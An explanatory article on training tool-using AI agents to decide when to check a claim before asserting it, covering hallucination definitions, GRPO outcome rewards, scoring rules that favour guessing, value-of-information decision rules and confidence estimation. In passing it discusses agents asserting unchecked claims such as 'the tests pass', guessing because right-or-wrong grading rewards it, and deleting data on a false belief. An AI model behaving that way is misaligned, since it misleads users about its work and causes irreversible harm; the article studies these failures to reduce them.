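# Training tool-using agents to check claims before asserting them

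## What it means for an agent to check a claim

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting which words come next. An agent is a language model that can also act, for example by searching the web, running code or opening files. Training an agent to check its claims means teaching it, mostly through rewards, when to look something up before stating it as true. Suppose a user asks an agent with a search tool whether NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, still has the function `numpy.trapz`, which estimates the area under a curve. The agent can answer at once from what it learned in training, search for the answer, or say that it does not know.

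A model's memory is a poor guide to whether a library function still exists. NumPy's developers deprecated `numpy.trapz` in version 2.0, a warning that it would later be removed, and removed it in version 2.4.0 in favour of `numpy.trapezoid`. If most of a model's training text predates version 2.4.0, that text contains plenty of code in which `numpy.trapz` works and perhaps none in which it fails. The model could settle the question by searching for the release notes, though the answer may change with the next release. NumPy 2.5.0, released on 21 June 2026, ended support for many more features that the 2.0 series had deprecated (NumPy, 2026).

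A *claim* is a statement that the agent presents to its user as true, such as "`numpy.trapz` still works" or, after the agent has edited some code, "the tests pass". A *tool* is anything outside the model that the agent can call and get a result from, such as a search engine, a code interpreter or a camera. A *check* is a tool call that the agent makes to find out whether a claim is true. *Answering from memory* means answering from what the model learned in training, without a tool call. The agent can't know from memory that the tests pass, because its training data can't contain the results of running code it has just edited. *Abstention* means declining to give a definite answer, for example by saying "I don't know".

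*Hallucination* has more than one definition. OpenAI's article *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". The research paper behind it, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), uses the word in the same sense but mentions a common alternative, in which a hallucination is any output not grounded in the training data or the prompt. The first definition depends on whether the statement is true, and the second on where it came from. An agent that guesses and happens to be right has not hallucinated under the first definition, even though it did the same thing as an agent that guessed wrong.

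### Supported claims and correct claims

A claim is *supported* if the evidence the agent has seen is enough to establish it. Support and truth can come apart in both directions. Suppose the user in the example has NumPy 2.4.0 installed:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | Supported and true: the agent reads the release notes and reports that the function is gone. | Supported but false: the agent reads a documentation page labelled "current", which nobody has updated, and reports that the function is still there. |
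| Unsupported | Lucky guess: without looking, the agent answers that the function is gone, because libraries often drop old functions. | Unsupported and false: without looking, the agent answers that the function is still there. |

An answer can be supported by a quoted source and still be false. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz et al., 2022) describes GopherCite, a system that answers questions and attaches a quotation from a web page. Human raters were told to mark an answer as supported only if the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out popular misconceptions, raters judged 59.3% of the answers both plausible and supported, but only 22.2% both truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, for example, the system answered "wings"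 and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Part of the gap comes from requiring a quotation, because few web pages state that Red Bull does not make wings grow, which leaves the system little to quote in support of the true answer. The gap is presumably smaller on ordinary questions.

A user who sees only the agent's final sentence cannot tell these cells apart. Suppose an agent answers 100 questions about library functions from memory and gets 80 right. The user receives 100 equally confident sentences and cannot tell which 20 are wrong. The user needs a true answer for the current decision, but support affects how far to rely on the agent for the next question, when a guess may not turn out right. Agents do skip checks they could make. *Why Didn't It Check?* (Bronder, 2026) reports unsupported claims in 33 of 512 responses from one model, which could have settled each question with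 a single tool call.

Memory doesn't fit neatly into the table. A model that names the capital of France without searching has seen that fact many times in training, so it seems more sensible to treat its training as evidence than to call the answer a lucky guess. But training is much more dependable for some facts than for others. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on errors for arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern, such as birthdays. After pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, its error rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share of them that appeared exactly once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays appeared once, the model should get at least roughly 20% of birthday questions wrong. The bound applies to models whose probabilities match the frequencies in their training text, which pretraining tends to produce. Later training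 can lower the error rate by teaching the model to abstain. Still, the bound explains why a model can be near perfect on capitals and unreliable on what happened to a particular function in a particular software release.

### History

In early systems, the model had little control over whether to search. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a text-only web browser, trained it on about 6,000 human demonstrations of answering questions with the browser, and then used human comparisons of its answers to improve them. The model had to collect quotations as it browsed so that the people judging its answers would not have to research each one themselves. GopherCite (Menick and colleagues, 2022) sent every question to Google Search but could decline to answer. When it abstained on the lowest-scoring third of questions in one set of factual questions, the share of good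 answers among the rest rose from 80% to 90%. *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) let the model decide when to call a tool and which one to use, including a calculator and a search engine, after learning from a handful of demonstrations per tool. *WebGPT* had already tried training browsing and answering together with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. A model of human preferences supplied the scores, but the best version of *WebGPT* did not use reinforcement learning. More search agents trained with reinforcement learning appeared in 2025, including *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues), *ReSearch* and *DeepDiver*. *Search-R1* based its scores only on whether the final answer was correct.

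### Rollouts, rewards and GRPO

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a scoring rule rates the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. One complete attempt is a *rollout*. In the NumPy case, the model might write a few lines of reasoning and then a search query. The surrounding software runs the search and adds the results to the text, and the model then writes either another query or a final answer.

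The *reward* is the number that the scoring rule gives. An *outcome reward* depends only on whether the final answer is correct, and is typically 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. A *process reward* is for a single step, such as a search that found the release notes or the decision to stop searching.

Many of these agents learn by Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second model, often about as large as the first, to predict how much reward to expect, and judges each attempt against that prediction. GRPO does without the second model. It samples a group of rollouts of the same task, 64 of them in the *DeepSeekMath* experiments, and judges each one against the others. If the $G$ rollouts in a group earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the *advantage*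 of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Training then raises the probability of the words in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one. Two further terms limit how far an update can move the model. Since the advantage is purely a comparison with the rest of the group, developers often sample far more answers per prompt than they would with other methods, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes.

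For a group of four rollouts on the `numpy.trapz` question, scored by an outcome reward, the mean and standard deviation of the rewards might both be 0.5.

| What the agent does | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches and reads the release notes | The function is gone | 1 | +1 |
| Answers from memory | The function is gone | 1 | +1 |
| Answers from memory | The function is still there | 0 | −1 |
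| Abstains | I don't know | 0 | −1 |

A lucky guess is reinforced as much as an answer the agent looked up, and an honest abstention is discouraged as much as a false claim. Training over many tasks can still make searching more common if rollouts with a search are right more often than rollouts without one. But this signal exists only on average, and it disappears on any task where all the rollouts earn the same reward, because every reward then equals the mean.

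Credit is also coarse because GRPO, when used with an outcome reward, gives every step of a rollout the same advantage. This limitation motivates *VeriGate* (2026) and other work on process rewards. If the first rollout in the table had run two pointless searches after finding the release notes, training would have reinforced those too. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO that scores individual steps. A separate model rates each step, the procedure normalizes the ratings across the group, and each word receives the sum of the normalized ratings from its own step to the end of the rollout. A step's rating therefore also raises or lowers the credit given to the steps before it. This method requires a trustworthy rating for every step.

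### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

The abstaining rollout in that table lost out because the scoring rule had no place for it. Kalai and colleagues turn this into a general argument about why hallucinations persist. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", and suppose the model's best guess has probability $p$ of being correct. Then

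$$\text{expected score of guessing} = p \times 1 + (1 - p) \times 0 = p$$

$$\text{expected score of abstaining} = 0$$

Under this rule, guessing is the better choice whenever $p$ is above zero. This holds even for guessing a stranger's birthday at random, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

OpenAI compared two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini abstained on 1% of the questions, got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, got 22% right and 26% wrong. The older model is slightly ahead on accuracy, but if each wrong answer loses a point, it scores −51 per hundred questions and the newer model scores −4. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. These include SWE-bench, which scores agents on whether their software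 patches pass a set of tests.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes penalizing wrong answers, as some school examinations have long done. For a chosen confidence threshold $t$, a correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, and an abstention scores 0. If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct, its expected score is $p - (1-p)\,t/(1-t) = (p-t)/(1-t)$, so guessing beats abstaining only when $p$ is greater than $t$. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75, and 9 points at 0.9. The paper recommends stating the penalty in the question itself, because the right threshold depends on the stakes and a model cannot adjust to a rule it has not seen.

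*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple fix for hallucination on four leading models. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. Wrong answers fell for all four models, but so did accuracy, so a developer who selected by accuracy would have rejected the fix. This shows that accuracy scores can discourage a fix that works, but it does not measure how much of the hallucination in deployed models this incentive accounts for.

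The argument mainly concerns benchmarks, but an outcome reward applies the same right-or-wrong grade during training, where there is more direct evidence. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a reward that gives 1 to a correct answer or an explicit statement of uncertainty and 0 to a wrong answer. Before this training, the model, Qwen3-8B, rarely abstained. Afterwards it abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Overall accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms. A model could earn a perfect score on short questions under this reward by always abstaining. Qwen3-8B did not go that far, but the size of the reward for abstaining clearly matters. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied it and found that moderate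 rewards for "I don't know" reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

A tool gives the agent a third option, which is to check before answering. Let $q$ be the probability that the agent's answer is correct after it has checked. If the reward has no penalty for searching, the expected score of checking first is $q$. An agent that would be right 60% of the time from memory and 95% of the time after a search scores higher on average by searching, so a reward based only on the final answer can teach it to search without rewarding searching directly.

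Kalai and colleagues argue that their result on guessing also holds for models with search. Some questions have no findable answer, such as the birthday of someone who never made it public, and when the search finds nothing, the agent still has to choose between a guess worth $p$ and an abstention worth 0. The tool also has to suit the claim. A web search will not help a model that miscounts the letters in a word, though a line of code would. And where memory is already good, $q$ is barely higher than $p$, so a reward based only on the final answer gives the agent almost no reason to prefer searching over answering from memory, or the reverse, however slow or expensive the search is.

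## Deciding whether a check is worth its cost

An agent deciding whether to search should consider more than accuracy. A wrong drug dose does more harm than a wrong film date, a search takes time and money, and "I don't know" can be almost as useful as an answer or no use at all. Using decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, an agent can compare these factors on one scale by estimating the expected loss of each option and choosing the option with the smallest loss.

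### The decision rule

As before, $p$ is the agent's chance of being right from memory and $q$ is its chance of being right after a check. Let $L$ be the harm from a false claim, $A$ the cost of abstaining and $c$ the cost of the check, all in the same unit. A correct answer has zero cost.

An agent that doesn't check can answer from memory, at an expected loss of $(1-p)L$, or abstain, at a loss of $A$. It should take the cheaper option:

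$$\text{loss without a check} = \min((1-p)L,\ A)$$

After a check the agent has the same choice, with $q$ in place of $p$, and it has paid $c$ either way:

$$\text{loss with a check} = c + \min((1-q)L,\ A)$$

The agent should check when the loss with a check is smaller. Sometimes abstaining is not an option, for example when the agent must write one function name or another to finish a program. Then $A$ drops out and the condition becomes

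$$(q-p)L > c$$

A check is worth making if the gain in accuracy, multiplied by the harm of an error, exceeds the cost of the check. A *missed check* is one that was available and worth making, but that the agent did not make. A *needless check* is one that could not improve the answer enough to be worth making.

Here are three cases with $L = 100$, $A = 20$ and $c = 2$:

| Question | $p$ | $q$ | Loss without a check | Loss with a check | Best choice |
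|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a library still have a certain function? | 0.90 | 0.97 | min(10, 20) = 10 | 2 + min(3, 20) = 5 | Check |
| What is the capital of France? | 0.99 | 0.97 | min(1, 20) = 1 | 2 + min(3, 20) = 5 | Answer from memory |
| When was a little-known person born? | 0.50 | 0.60 | min(50, 20) = 20 | 2 + min(40, 20) = 22 | Abstain at once |

For the library function, memory is right nine times in ten, so most checks will only confirm it. Checking is still the better policy, because the rare error does enough harm to justify the time spent on all the checks. For the capital of France, the search lowers accuracy slightly, because language models do get misled by search results. An ideal reasoner could ignore a bad web page, so it would never expect more evidence to make it less accurate. For the birthday, the search raises accuracy by ten points but leaves the agent too unreliable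 to answer, so it would search and then abstain anyway.

$L$ and $A$ also determine how confident the agent must be to answer rather than abstain. Answering is better when $(1-p)L < A$, or equivalently when $p > 1 - A/L$, which is 0.8 here. The value $1 - A/L$ is the confidence threshold $t$ in the scoring rule Kalai and colleagues proposed.

### Why an average can mislead

The birthday example assumes that every search leaves the agent 60% sure. Real searches are more uneven. Suppose that 21% of searches find a source that is 98% reliable, and the other 79% find nothing and leave the agent with its original 50% guess. The average is unchanged, since $0.21 \times 0.98 + 0.79 \times 0.50 \approx 0.60$. But the agent can see which kind of search it has had. It can answer when it finds the source and abstain when it doesn't, so its expected loss is

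$$2 + 0.21 \times \min(2, 20) + 0.79 \times \min(50, 20) \approx 18.2$$

This is less than the 20 it would lose by abstaining immediately, so checking is better, even though $p$, the average $q$ and all the costs are the same as before.

In general, if a check can have several results $o$, each with probability $P(o)$ and each leaving the agent's best answer with a probability $q_o$ of being right, then

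$$\text{loss with a check} = c + \sum_o P(o)\,\min((1-q_o)L,\ A)$$

This sum is never larger than the loss calculated from the average $q$, because the agent can choose separately for each result. Using the average therefore never overstates the value of a check, but it can make a worthwhile check look worthless. The two calculations agree when every possible result would lead to the same decision, for example when the agent would answer regardless of what the check found.

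This depends on the agent recognizing when a search has failed. If it answered every time, including the 79% of cases where it had found nothing, its expected loss would be about 41.9, more than twice the loss from abstaining without a search.

### Value of information

An agent should run a check only if the result would reduce its expected loss by more than the check's cost. Decision theorists call this reduction the value of information, and the standard reference is a 1966 paper by Ronald Howard. *ToolGate* (2026), which studies agents that work with images, applies Howard's idea to tool calls and says an agent should seek outside evidence only when the expected gain in performance exceeds the cost. In the uneven birthday search, the expected loss falls from 20 to about 16.2 before counting the cost of the search, so the information is worth about 3.8, which is more than the search's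 cost of 2.

A check is useful only if its result could change what the agent does. If every search left the agent 60% sure of the birthday, it would abstain whether or not it searched, so searching wouldn't help even if it took no time or compute.

A check can be worth at most $\min((1-p)L, A)$, because that is the whole expected loss, which a perfect check would remove. For the capital of France this limit is 1 and the search costs 2, so the search would not be worthwhile even if the search engine were perfect. This test doesn't require an estimate of $q$.

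The exact value of a tool call is hard to measure because a single rollout shows the outcome either with the call or without it. The agents in *ToolGate* can call one tool to read the text in an image and another to locate objects. To study whether calls were useful, the researchers forced the agent to answer immediately before and after a call and compared its preferred answers. The deployed system does not use these forced answers. Its controller learns which calls were decisive from a rougher label based on the whole attempt.

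*Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) uses a closely related rule. A model can either answer a factual question directly or retrieve a document first, and the ideal policy is to retrieve when $\gamma q \ge p$. The discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, accounts for the delay and expense of retrieval. With $p = 0.90$ and $q = 0.97$, retrieval is worthwhile as long as $\gamma$ is at least about 0.93. This rule is simpler than the one above, but it has no separate term for the harm of a false claim, and the model has to answer in the end.

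An agent can also get the information by asking the user. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had agents weigh the expected benefit of a clarifying question against the burden of answering it. They tested the method on the game 20 Questions, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. Without any tuning, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, by up to 1.36 points of utility where questions were burdensome. The usual alternative is a fixed confidence threshold, such as asking whenever the agent is less than 90% sure, but any given threshold suits only one combination of stakes and burden. If the agent must answer, the break-even confidence is $q - c/L$, where $q$ is its chance of being right after asking, $c$ is the burden of the question and $L$ is the loss from a false claim. With $q = 0.97$ and $c = 2$, the break-even confidence is 0.95 when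 $L$ is 100, but only 0.77 when $L$ is 10.

### When to stop checking

An agent can usually search more than once, so it has to decide after each result whether to answer, abstain or search again. Statisticians call this an optimal stopping problem. Abraham Wald's *Sequential Analysis* (1947) treated the same choice in testing and inspection. An inspector can decide after each item whether to accept the batch, reject it or examine another, instead of fixing the number of items in advance. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026) applies cost-aware stopping to tool use by language-model agents.

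If $s$ is everything the agent has seen so far, $p_s$ its current chance of being right and $s'$ what it will have seen after one more check, the lowest loss it can expect is

$$V(s) = \min\{(1-p_s)L,\ \ A,\ \ c + E[V(s')]\}$$

where $E$ is the average over the possible results. The three terms are answering now, abstaining now, and paying for another check before facing the same choice again.

An agent that looks only one step ahead can stop checking too early. Suppose a user asks whether `numpy.trapz` will run on their machine, and the agent is 90% sure that it will. The agent can look up the user's NumPy version and read the release notes. Each check adds 2 to the loss, and a wrong answer adds 100. Neither fact helps without the other, but together they make the agent 97% sure. Answering now has an expected loss of 10. One check would raise it to 12, so an agent that judges each check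 separately would answer immediately, even though doing both would lower the expected loss to 7.

The opposite mistake is to keep searching because of the effort already spent, which the formula doesn't include. In the birthday example, finding the reliable source would cut the loss from 20 to 2, a gain of 18. After a search that finds nothing, another search at a cost of 2 is worth making only if it has more than an 11% chance of finding that source. That chance presumably falls with each failure, as the agent runs out of promising queries.

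### Need, utility and affordability

Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, measured how far models' tool use is from ideal. They divide the decision into three parts:

- *Need* is whether the model's answer without the tool falls below an acceptable quality.
- *Utility* is the model's score with the tool minus its score without it, and can be negative.
- *Affordability* is whether the gain justifies the cost. If a budget allows only $K$ calls, the best plan spends them on the $K$ largest gains.

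A model that already answers perfectly cannot gain from a tool, so the model's need for a tool sets an upper limit on the tool's utility. The value of information is limited in the same way.

Each model did every task without the tool, with the tool compulsory, and with the choice left to the model. Comparing the first two conditions shows whether a call would have helped on a given question. The experiment covered OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and six open models with 3 billion to 120 billion parameters. Three tasks used web search and three used a calculator. In the main search task, the model wrote a paragraph about each of 500 people, places and other things that had come up in real ChatGPT conversations. GPT-4o split each paragraph into claims and checked them on the web, and the score was the share that were correct.

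The table gives the scores of four of the seven models on that task and, in parentheses, the share of questions on which each model searched. The last column gives the score each model would get if it searched on exactly the questions where searching raised its score, which nobody could identify in advance.

| Model | Never search | Always search | Model decides | Best in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
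| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |

Mistral never searched and Llama always did, so neither was really deciding whether to search. GPT-5.5 searched about a third of the time and scored no better than from memory. Its hindsight score is much higher than its score with compulsory search, which suggests that searching helped on some questions and hurt on others. But the hindsight scores overstate what a decision rule could achieve, because they take the better of two noisy scores for every question, so part of the gap is luck.

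Wu and colleagues sorted GPT-OSS-120B's 500 answers into low, middle and high bands of accuracy. Without search, 350 answers fell in the low or middle band, and searching moved 44% of those to a higher one. The other 150 were in the high band, and searching moved 32% of them down. Some of that decline is probably noise, since answers picked for their high scores tend to score lower when graded again. Still, the decline is evidence that $q$ can be lower than $p$. The search tool returned only titles, short extracts and links for up to five results, so an agent that could open the pages might do better.

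In 58% of all cases, the answer stayed in the same band. A check is needless only if the agent could have known beforehand that it was unlikely to be worth making, so the 58% figure doesn't show how many searches were needless. In the library example above, nine checks in ten confirm what the agent already believed, and the agent is right to make all of them.

Using a calculator can lower a model's score, even though the tool is free and never returns a noisy result. On word problems with large numbers, Llama 3.2 3B called the calculator 97% of the time and scored 0.02. When the experimenters kept only its earliest calls, capped at 20% of the questions, its score rose to 0.14. The model often failed to use the calculator properly, so $q$ depends on both the tool and the model's skill with it.

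Wu and colleagues also asked the models, without mentioning any tool, whether they knew the answer or needed help. GPT-OSS-120B mostly searched when it had said it needed help. GPT-5.5 sometimes searched after saying it didn't need help, and it misjudged its need both ways, skipping some useful checks and making some needless ones. When limited to $K$ calls, the models used them poorly and often exceeded the limit. The comparison is somewhat harsh because it measures the first $K$ calls a model makes against the best $K$ across all the questions, and a model that sees questions one at a time can't know whether a more valuable call is coming.

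Small classifiers that read a model's internal activity predicted need better than most of the models' own statements did, but utility was much harder to predict. Need depends only on the model and the question, while utility also depends on what the tool returns and what the model does with it, so $p$ in the decision rule is easier to estimate than $q$.

The framework leaves out abstention. On the open-ended tasks, a refusal contains no claims and scores 0, the same as an answer in which every claim is false. The results are therefore evidence about the simpler rule, $(q-p)L > c$, and not about whether a model says "I don't know" when it should.

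### What changes the balance in practice

**Facts that change.** As with NumPy's functions, $p$ is lower for prices, office-holders and anything else that may have changed since training. A check does not always settle such questions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave, gives Paraguay's population as an example. It says the model should search and report an estimate of about 6.97 million for January 2025, rather than recall the 2022 census figure of about 6.11 million. A population doesn't normally grow by 14% in under three years, so most of the difference probably comes from how the two sources count people. An agent that found both figures should say so.

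**Exact calculation.** For long multiplications, $p$ is low, $q$ is close to 1 and $c$ is tiny, so the agent should almost always use a calculator or run code. But $p$ can vary widely between questions of the same form. Another example in the *Model Spec* involves MD5, which converts any text into a 32-character string called a hash. The hash of "hello" appears in many programming tutorials, so a model may well remember it. For "gremlin", the model should admit that it isn't sure and recommend a dedicated tool. If it can run code, it can compute the hash itself.

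**High stakes.** Raising $L$ makes a check more valuable, but only up to a point. The table shows the library question again, with $p = 0.90$, $q = 0.97$, $A = 20$ and $c = 2$, assuming that every check leaves the agent 97% sure:

| Harm of a false claim | Loss without a check | Loss with a check | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2.3 | Answer from memory |
| 100 | 10 | 5 | Check |
| 1,000 | 20 | 22 | Abstain at once |

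When a false claim carries a loss of 1,000, the agent has to be 98% sure before it answers, and this check can't make it that sure. A better check that left it 99.9% sure would reduce the loss to 3. High stakes therefore call for stronger evidence, perhaps from several independent sources, rather than just one more search. In practice, $A$ often rises with the stakes as well, because a person facing a serious decision needs an answer from somewhere.

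**Irreversible actions.** If an agent deletes a folder because it wrongly believes a backup exists, nobody can undo the damage, so $L$ is very large. Listing the backup's contents takes almost no time, so the agent should do it even when it is 99% confident. When an action is easy to undo, trying it might be the quickest check. For example, an agent that is unsure whether `numpy.trapz` exists can call it in a test script and see whether Python reports an error.

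A check is worth more when later steps depend on the claim. Suppose a check takes 2 units of work and would raise an agent's confidence from 95% to 99%, and an error would take 20 units to fix. The check would save $0.04 \times 20 = 0.8$ units on average, so it isn't worth running. But if the agent will build ten more steps on the claim, and each would take another 10 units to redo, an error would take 120 units to fix. The check would then save 4.8 units on average, so it is worth running. Agents should therefore check early assumptions more readily than the same facts in a final remark. They should also be readier to check a claim like "the tests pass", because a developer may release the software based on it.

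Besides taking money and time, a check can have harmful side effects. A search query can reveal a user's private information to an outside company, and running a script to test it can overwrite the user's data. $c$ should include the expected harm from such side effects.

### What developers ask of their models

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. In the terms used here, the loss from abstaining falls between the losses from a right and a wrong answer, and hedging is an added option. OpenAI gives no numbers for the ranking. If a hedged right answer meant a loss of 5 and a hedged wrong one a loss of 40, with $L = 100$ and $A = 20$ as before, an agent that is 70% sure would expect to lose 30 by answering flatly, 20 by abstaining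 and 15.5 by hedging. A check that made it 97% sure would still be better, with an expected loss of 5.

OpenAI wants the model to use "reasoning and tools to improve confidence when appropriate", rather than hedge about something it could easily check. As a rule of thumb, the model should mention uncertainty whenever doing so would or should affect what the user does, considering how unsure it is and how much harm an error could cause. When it lacks information, it should first look in the context, files or the web, and ask the user only if it is still uncertain. It should also weigh the harm from possible mistakes against the user's time. Together, these instructions are an informal version of the decision rule. But they are "guidelines", the weakest of the document's five levels of authority, which the context of a conversation can implicitly override.

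According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a September 2025 update to the Model Spec told models to minimize and disclose irreversible actions and to prefer reversible ones. An August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which matters because a user's question can contain a claim that needs checking. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains how the company reorganized the guidance around five values on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes one of them, honesty and transparency, as being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. This covers an agent's reports on its own work as well as facts about the world.

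Under the October 2026 version, models should also treat the side effects of their actions as real unless instructed otherwise, even when the task looks like a simulation or a test. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this rule in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and objects that it should cover all effects, not only side effects. The rule matters for checking because an agent that believed it was in a test might assume errors were harmless and skip every check. Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI moved the section on controlling side effects from the highest level of authority to one that users can override.

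Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's principles and rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which puts more emphasis on character and virtue. Anthropic's approach presumably relies more on the model's judgement to weigh costs. Both kinds of written guidance describe what a developer is aiming for. OpenAI acknowledged in the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* that its models did not yet fully follow it, and GPT-5.5, released in 2026, still skipped needed searches and made needless ones in the experiments by Wu and colleagues.

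## Estimating what the model already knows

The decision rule needs $p$, the chance that the model's memory is right. A single answer is either right or wrong, so researchers judge estimates of $p$ over many questions. The estimates are *calibrated* if, for example, about 70% of the answers rated at 70% are correct. They should also rank questions well, which researchers often measure with AUROC. This is the probability that the estimate of $p$ is higher for a randomly chosen question the model can answer from memory than for a randomly chosen one it can't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. An agent with a fixed number of searches mainly needs a good ranking, but comparing $(q-p)L$ with $c$ requires calibrated estimates.

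### Sampling the question several times

The most direct method is to ask the question repeatedly and compare the answers:

1. Run the model several times on the same question, without tools and with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. Another language model often does this.
3. Use the share of samples in the largest group as the estimate of $p$. If a reference answer is available, count the correct samples instead.

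Suppose a model answers a question about someone's year of birth eight times. Six samples give 1912, one gives 1915 and one gives 1921, so the agreement is 0.75. If an agent uses this as $p$, with $L = 100$, $A = 20$, $c = 2$ and $q = 0.97$ as in the library example, its expected loss is 20 without a check and 5 with one, so it should check.

Eight samples give only a rough figure. The model's long-run rate of answering 1912 could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 97% (a 95% confidence interval). That hardly matters here, because nearly the whole range lies below 0.95, the break-even confidence calculated earlier for an agent that must answer. If the penalty for a false claim were only 10, the break-even point would be 0.77, and eight samples could not show whether the model's rate was above or below it.

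More samples would not show that 1912 is correct. If the person was born in 1915, the model was right once in eight attempts, and an agent that gives the most common answer will be wrong. A model trained on many web pages that contain the same misconception may repeat it in all eight samples. Agreement among samples is therefore useful only if it tends to match accuracy across many questions.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested whether agreement among a model's sampled answers matches their accuracy. They drew 50 samples per question in over 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics, with models of 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Agreement closely matched accuracy for nearly all base models, which have had only pretraining, when they answered in a word or a sentence. This was true even of small models. They suggest that pretraining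 removes errors in confidence that are easy to correct. If a model put 70% of its probability on answers that were right only 60% of the time, lowering that probability would improve its predictions of text.

Agents have usually had further training, which can break this match. Nakkiran and colleagues found that many such models were overconfident, so agreement on six of eight samples will often overstate $p$. Agreement can also understate $p$. When base models reasoned step by step through school mathematics problems, the most common answer was almost always right even when the samples agreed only weakly. A developer can correct for both errors by checking how often the most common answer was right on past questions of the same kind where six of eight samples agreed.

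Another approach is to train the model so that agreement among its answers is a better sign that they are correct. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) notes that rewards based only on correctness are known to worsen calibration. Its method adds a reward for correct rollouts that agree with the rest of their GRPO group and for incorrect rollouts that disagree with it. This requires no extra sampling during training because GRPO already produces several rollouts per question. After deployment, an agent would still have to generate several answers to measure agreement, which could easily use more resources than the search it was meant to avoid.

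### Stated confidence and token probabilities

A method that takes less compute is to ask the model how sure it is. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. They also had models judge whether their own proposed answers were true, and trained models to predict whether they knew an answer before giving one. These predictions partly carried over to new kinds of question but were less well calibrated there. Later researchers have made similar predictions with small classifiers that leave the model unchanged.

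Token probabilities require even less extra computation, because the model already produces them. A token is a word or part of a word, and the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter "B" directly measures the model's confidence in that answer. In a free-form answer, the probability is split among phrasings such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris", so a low value may reflect uncertainty about the wording rather than the fact.

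FLARE, which Jiang and colleagues described in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2023), used token probabilities to decide when to search. It drafted the next sentence of an answer, and if any token had a low probability, it used the draft to search and then rewrote the sentence. It matched or beat the alternatives on four long-answer tasks. *Self-RAG* (Asai and colleagues, 2023) trained a model to write special markers that showed whether to retrieve a document and whether the document supported the answer. Its 7- and 13-billion-parameter models outperformed ChatGPT on several tasks. Agents such as *Search-R1* have since replaced those markers with ordinary search calls, and they learn when to search from rewards on whole attempts.

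*Adaptive Retrieval Without Self-Knowledge?* (2025) gave evidence that simple measures could compete with these more elaborate systems. Searching only when the model was uncertain beat searching every time, and needed on average fewer than one search and at most two model calls per question. Some complex methods were slightly more accurate on certain datasets, but they called the model and the search tool several times. An ideal estimate of when to search would have done better than any of these methods.

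### Probes on internal activations

While a model processes a question, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A *probe* is a small classifier trained on activations, and here it predicts whether the model can answer without a tool. To build one, a developer has the model answer some questions without tools, records which answers are right, and trains the probe to predict those results from the activations at the last token of each question.

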